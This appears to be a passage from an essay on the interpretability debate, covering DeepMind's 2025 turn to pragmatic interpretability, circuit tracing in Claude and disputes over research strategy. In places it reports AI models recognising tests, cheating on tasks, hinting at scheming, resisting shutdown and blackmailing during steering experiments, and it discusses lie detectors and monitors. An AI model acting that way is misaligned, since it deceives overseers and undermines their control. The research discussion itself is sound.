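The best choice of test can depend on who has access to the model's internals. In the invented example of 100 flawed models, an internal test found 18 that the first behavioural test had missed, while a second behavioural test of the same cost found 10. A developer who can run either test should choose the internal one, but an evaluator without access to the internals can run only the behavioural one.

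An outsider can't run the internal test on the developer's closed model, but might develop it on an open model and hope that it works on the closed one and that the developer adopts it. If the chance that both happen is one in three, the expected gain is 6 models, so the outsider should choose the second behavioural test. The developer and the outsider can therefore recommend different research even when they agree on every number.

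A regulator may be able to demand access, but it then has to justify its decisions to companies and courts. It would probably give extra weight to evidence that a second evaluator can reproduce, which favours behavioural tests. Greenblatt expects behavioural evidence to be more persuasive for much the same reason.

A regulator may need access to a model's internals even if they are little help in finding flaws. For example, nobody can check Anthropic's steering results for Sonnet 4.5 directly from the model's ordinary outputs. As developers use more evidence of this kind to argue that a model is safe, an evaluator without access to internals has to take more of the argument on trust.

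Whether internals are worth the effort therefore depends partly on whose work they are supposed to improve. Limited access is a problem for someone who wants the public to be able to check developers, but someone who wants to help developers find flaws can discount it. A person could change their mind about the value of internals without changing their mind about any experiment, if they came to believe that outside evaluators will, or won't, get real access to activations.

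## Google DeepMind's 2025 change of course and the replies

Researchers with the same access to a model still disagree about how to use it. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, which can study Gemini's internals more freely than almost anyone, announced in December 2025 that it had given up its goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. The argument that followed was more about what kind of research is useful than about any single experiment.

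### Studying a model as a biologist would

By then many researchers had turned to model biology. They study particular behaviours of a trained model as a biologist studies an organism, without claiming to reverse-engineer all of it. They compare models to living things because evolution and training are both simple processes that, through a long series of small improvements, produce something intricate that nobody designed. In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda described mechanistic interpretability as trying to be "the biology of AI".

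The best-known example is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the steps between a prompt and the next word in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Because single neurons are hard to interpret, they first built a more readable stand-in for the model, using a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a transcoder with 30 million features to imitate the parts of the model that process each token separately, and kept the original attention heads.

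The stand-in never matches the model exactly, so for each prompt the researchers add error nodes for whatever the features fail to reproduce. They then build an attribution graph by working out how strongly each active feature influences later features and the output, discarding the weak influences, and grouping similar features by hand. In an invented example, the feature for saying "Austin" might receive 4 units of influence from Texas, 3 from the idea of naming a capital, 1 directly from Dallas and 2 from an error node, so the graph would account for 8 of the 10 units.

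The real prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to make "Austin" more likely. The graph also links Dallas directly to Austin, so the model seems to use a memorised shortcut as well as the two-step route.

An attribution graph describes the stand-in, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it by intervening on Claude itself. Claude named other state capitals when they suppressed the Dallas features, and answered "Sacramento" when they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland.

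Some of the results surprised the researchers. They had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of a line. But after a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found such features in about half the poems they examined.

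They estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they explained only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They warn that finding no problem in a model with this method would be very modest evidence that the model was safe. When the method works, a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and get the overall picture in an hour or two.

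Both sides of the dispute cite this work in support of their views. Nanda cites it as an example of useful but highly incomplete understanding. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao counts circuit tracing as another route to full understanding, one that gives up some rigour so that it can be applied to frontier models. Lindsey and colleagues describe their goal as reverse engineering. The two sides disagree about the other three quarters of the prompts. Gao can see them as work still to be done, while Nanda's team doubts that anyone needs to finish it.

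### Why Nanda's team changed course

One reason the team gives is that models have become more interesting to study. They now recognise tests, cheat on tasks and show hints of scheming, and researchers can create such behaviour in open models when it doesn't arise by itself. A few years ago people could only speculate about most of this.

The other reason Nanda gives is that ambitious work, including his own team's, had made less progress than he had hoped. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) still left large errors, and models had meanwhile become harder to explain. A modern agent may write thousands of tokens of reasoning and call several tools before it acts, so its behaviour comes from many passes through the network.

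The team's impression is that a network contains some legible structure, which drives the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. Interpretability has succeeded with the legible part, and the team is willing to leave the tail unexplained as long as it can ignore it or limit its effects. This is reasonable if dangerous behaviour depends mainly on the legible structure. But Hendrycks and Hiscott expect risks to arise in rare cases that no simple rule covers, so on their view the tail may be the part that matters.

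Nanda had mostly changed his mind before the announcement. Wiblin summarises Nanda's view in July as having moved from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

The team's programme starts with what Nanda calls a North Star, an intermediate goal that would help the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Once they have a North Star, researchers look for a proxy task on today's models and ask whether success at it would convince them that they had come closer to the goal.

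In one project that the team supervised, researchers tried to control what a model learns from flawed training data. In their proxy task, every training example contained a misleading cue, and they had to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. After several ideas failed, they succeeded by removing the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training. The project used internals throughout, but the researchers could tell whether the method worked without explaining the whole network.

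Proxy tasks can also mislead. Nanda's example is a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now", which could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss any serious deception. He describes a subtler case in the interview with Wiblin. Researchers in David Bau's group edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the model gave train directions to Rome, which seemed to show that the edit had changed what it knew. But if a user mentioned loving the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could also answer "Rome". The edit had apparently made Rome override other facts without erasing the old one. A proxy task with questions only about the tower would not have revealed this, so the programme works only if researchers keep looking for flaws in their own tests.

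The team tries the simplest methods first, as it did when it investigated Gemini's apparent resistance to shutdown. Nanda advises researchers to spend a few days on prompting, steering and probes before they try anything elaborate, and to invent new methods only when the existing ones have failed. He would welcome a complicated method from ambitious research if it verifiably did better.

He also lists the beliefs that are "load-bearing", meaning that someone who rejects them has less reason to follow his advice. The team's main priority is making AGI go well, and it wants its work to help within about ten years. It is unsure when AGI will arrive, but considers the next two to five years likely enough to favour research that would be useful by then. Someone confident that AGI is much further off will feel less urgency, but Nanda thinks short feedback loops would still be better if AGI were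 20 years away, because in his view long-term progress generally consists of shorter steps that people can check.

### Exploring without a task

The programme allows curiosity-driven research within limits. Researchers should explore a setting that resembles future systems in important ways, then check after about two weeks whether they have found anything that leads to a testable prediction. If they haven't, Nanda suggests extending the exploration at most once.

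One project that followed this pattern compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and reconsidered. When the base model had to continue from "Wait", it also reconsidered fairly well. The researchers guessed that the base model could already reconsider but did not do so at the right times. To test this, they had the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to reconsider. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

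Jack Lindsey's five-person team at Anthropic explores more freely. According to Nanda, who asked Lindsey to compare their approaches, the team takes an interesting question and tries features, probes, steering and prefilling until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful along the way.

The team began the steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to see what would happen if they made the model treat a test as real use. A proxy task might have hurt this work. If the researchers had searched for the vector that produced the most misconduct, they could have found one that causes misconduct directly. Scoring vectors by how well they stopped the model from mentioning tests would not have been enough either, because many vectors did that without making the model blackmail anyone.

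Another project, led by Christina Lu, started from a vague question about the nature of the Assistant, the character a chatbot plays. After a month or two, the researchers noticed that the direction in which activations varied most seemed to represent this character. That gave them their first clear task, which was to test whether holding the model to that direction would make it harder to jailbreak. Nanda's team accepts that the project might have gone nowhere if it had begun with a proxy task. A strict two-week limit might also have ended it.

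Nanda attributes the success of Lindsey's team to good judgement about which leads to follow, and to its access. The team is among the first to examine each new Claude model and can read records of the model's training, so it has a good chance of finding something wherever it looks. He expects most of his readers lack these advantages and should keep to the limits.

His own team has similar access to Gemini. It read transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning and found some awareness of being tested, including one case where the model wrote "My trust in reality is fading". But the team reports that this work was much less productive before it had a goal in mind. So two teams with unusually good access drew different lessons about how early to set a goal, which suggests that temperament matters as well as access.

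### Newton, Darwin and ordinary progress

Richard Ngo, a researcher formerly at OpenAI, objected to this way of choosing research. In a comment under Nanda's post, he argued that reasoning about impact, comparative advantage and ten-year benefits steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories. Ngo had made much the same argument in a 2023 reply to *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, writing that breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand.

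Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of the world's progress is incremental, so anyone who thinks incremental work can reduce the risk from AI should generally favour it. In his post, Nanda thanks Shah for having been right about many of its points well before the team was, so Shah was partly defending his own position.

Their disagreement became clearer as the exchange went on. Ngo distinguished science, which might reveal something fundamental about intelligence, from engineering, which tries to make models safer without such insight. He also worried about safety work that mainly produces evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. He thought ambitious interpretability had aimed at science, while pragmatic interpretability aims at engineering and may end up as persuasion. For example, a method that stops models from behaving differently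 in tests could help fix them, or it could just supply alarming results.

Shah replied that "engineering" in this sense includes much of what most people would call science. He thinks methods such as monitoring chains of thought could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody can be sure in advance that they will. Ngo doesn't deny that this could happen, but he considers it luck and would rather not depend on it.

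Neither argument settles much by itself. Newton and Darwin are famous because they succeeded, and these examples leave out the curious people who worked for years and found nothing. Even if Shah is right that most progress is incremental, that may be because most people do incremental work, so it doesn't show what one more researcher should do.

An invented example shows what they would need to know. Suppose a researcher can fit 26 two-week explorations into a year, and each has a 2 per cent chance of leading to something important. The chance that at least one succeeds is

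1 − 0.98²⁶ ≈ 0.41

or 41 per cent. That beats a single year-long project with a 30 per cent chance of success. But if important discoveries show no promise in their first six months, the chance for each short exploration is close to zero, and the long project is far better. Nanda's limits therefore depend on good ideas usually giving some early sign.

Nanda grants that undirected research might produce more of the biggest breakthroughs, and says that his team disagrees about how much of it there should be. He thinks part of the field should do undirected research, but that the next researcher to choose a project should probably move towards pragmatism.

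Another commenter pointed out that curiosity also drove much of the progress in AI, including the progress that now worries safety researchers. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had been trying to understand cognition, and that deep learning grew when the field put this aside to improve measurable scores. If he is right about that history, interpretability researchers who organise their work around measurable tasks risk neglecting understanding too. Yogesh similarly complains that the pragmatic programme puts the metric ahead of understanding.

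David Bau, whose group made the Eiffel Tower edit, replied at a mechanistic interpretability workshop that December. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares the field's situation to a transformation that the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, went through in the seventeenth century.

### Incentives as explanations

Hendrycks thanked Nanda for changing course in public, since most people do it quietly, and then wrote that the outcome had been "entirely foreseeable". He had acted on his own doubts in 2021 by leaving interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a research agenda. The contrast vector that worked on Sonnet 4.5 is also closer to his top-down approach than to reverse engineering. But one team's decision to stop doesn't prove that the goal was unreachable, and Nanda writes that he can't rule out success with more time and investment.

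Hendrycks blames the field's long commitment to mechanistic interpretability partly on a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who did more than almost anyone to start that line of research. He and Hiscott also blame grantmakers and Anthropic's leadership. Others in the dispute have their own explanations of why researchers choose what they do. People can easily use such explanations to dismiss a conclusion without examining it, and the explanations are more useful when treated as claims that could turn out to be false.

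Nanda denies that his team changed course because it had to prove its worth to Google, and says it has a lot of freedom to pursue long-term impact. His denial is weak evidence, since people may not notice the pressure they are under, and a company can keep funding a team because its conclusions happen to be convenient. Better evidence for his account is that people outside the AI companies, including Jacob Steinhardt and Stephen Casper, had argued for broadly the same approach. OpenAI is also under commercial pressure, but Gao's group there kept working towards full understanding, so commercial pressure alone doesn't predict which approach a team will take. Gao cautions, though, that his essay is a personal opinion and may not represent his team.

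Anthropic's leaders promoted interpretability. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay, Dario Amodei writes that the founders made it central to the company's direction. He encourages academics and independent researchers to join the field and asks rival companies to spend more on it. But this doesn't show that researchers took up interpretability because of Anthropic's influence, or that they were wrong to. Some may have found the same arguments convincing.

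Nanda thinks researchers do too much curiosity-driven work for its value because many of them enjoy it most. This is plausible, and he admits that his own team is biased towards fancy techniques. But he accepts as fair the objection that it is "pretty hard to tell" whether ambitious reverse engineering in particular is overcrowded.

Even the size of the field is uncertain. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, by its chief executive Eric Ho, estimates that there are fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers worldwide. In the interview with Wiblin, Nanda speaks of a couple of hundred people in mechanistic interpretability. Both figures could be right, since Ho counts only full-time researchers. But Ho concludes that the field is remarkably small for its promise, while Nanda thinks that mechanistic interpretability is probably too popular compared with other alignment research.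 They disagree about how much another researcher would add, so a more exact count would not settle the question.

Goodfire is an interpretability company with an obvious interest in the answer, and it says in *intentional design* that it is developing technology to steer how models train. Anthropic also has a commercial interest. Amodei writes that the company will try to use interpretability to gain an advantage over competitors, especially in industries where customers need explanations for decisions, and that it is investing in interpretability startups. These interests are a reason to examine optimistic claims from either company more closely, but they are not evidence that the claims are false. A company that invests in interpretability also loses money if it is wrong.

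*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* complains that researchers gain little from using stricter tests. Suppose an older paper reports that a circuit accounts for 90 per cent of a behaviour under a lenient test, and a new paper reports 60 per cent for another circuit under a much stricter one. The new result could be the greater achievement, but it looks worse to anyone who compares only the percentages. One could test this claim by checking whether papers that use stricter tests have more trouble getting published or cited. If they don't, the shortage of rigorous work needs another explanation, such as the difficulty of doing it.

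Surveys and records could help test the other claims. A survey could show how many researchers call their work curiosity-driven, but it would be little help in judging whether that is too many. Asking what they would study if their salaries were guaranteed would be more revealing. Grant records show who paid for what, but a grantmaker may have followed researchers' interests instead of shaping them. Changes of job or topic are better evidence, because people usually give something up when they move. One commenter under Nanda's post was not following Google DeepMind's announcement, having announced a move away from mechanistic interpretability almost a year earlier because the ambitious version didn't seem to be working.

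### Amodei's goal for 2027

In his essay, Amodei set a goal for Anthropic that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also wrote that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years (between 2030 and 2035), meaning a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models.

By the end of 2026, Anthropic had made some progress towards the nearer goal. Its researchers were examining models' internals before release, and a verbaliser had helped them find a fault in training data.

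The published results were still far from reliable detection of most problems. Even with a verbaliser, auditing agents without access to the training data usually missed the hidden objective described earlier. Anthropic's own staff may do considerably better than automated agents, but the company released Opus 4.7 without fully explaining what its staff found when they suppressed the model's test awareness.

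The goal is also hard to check, because researchers have a complete list only of the problems they planted in a model. If "by 2027" includes all of that year, Anthropic had twelve months left, but it had not published a measure that outsiders could use to tell whether it had succeeded.

In the same essay, Amodei asked Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability. Neither company belongs entirely to one camp. Google DeepMind released the SAEs of Gemma Scope 2 three weeks after announcing its change of course, because the team still valued SAEs for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for. By late 2026, a year after publishing its sparse transformers, OpenAI was also working with Goodfire and considering monitoring activations. It was therefore pursuing both Gao's long-term research and some of the practical uses of internals that Nanda recommends.

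### Timelines and what counts as feedback

Beliefs about when dangerous AI will arrive can change which research looks best. Suppose a pragmatic project will produce 3 units of safety within two years, while a more fundamental programme has a 30 per cent chance of producing 20 units, an average of 6, but only after ten years. If there is a 60 per cent chance that dangerous systems will take more than ten years to arrive, the fundamental programme is worth 3.6 units and is the better choice. If the chance is 40 per cent, it is worth 2.4 units and the pragmatic project is better.

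The example treats both the deadline and the speed of research as fixed, but Amodei wants to change both. In April 2025, he thought extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, years before he expected an MRI for AI. He concluded that more people should work on interpretability and that governments should restrict exports of AI chips to China, to gain a lead of a year or two that could be used for safety work. Nanda also takes short timelines seriously, but he is advising individual researchers, who can do little about the deadline. Someone can therefore agree with both of them about timelines and still be unsure whether to work on full understanding.

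Even with longer timelines, Nanda would not fully agree with Gao, because they differ on what counts as progress. Both want regular evidence of it. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao calls good empirical feedback essential to a healthy field, although he also thinks open-ended exploration produces a disproportionate share of breakthroughs. He would accept a more faithful explanation of a small network as progress, while Nanda would ask what the explanation lets people do that they couldn't do before. Gao may think it is too early to ask that, since the explanation might become useful only once it has taught researchers how to understand a larger network.
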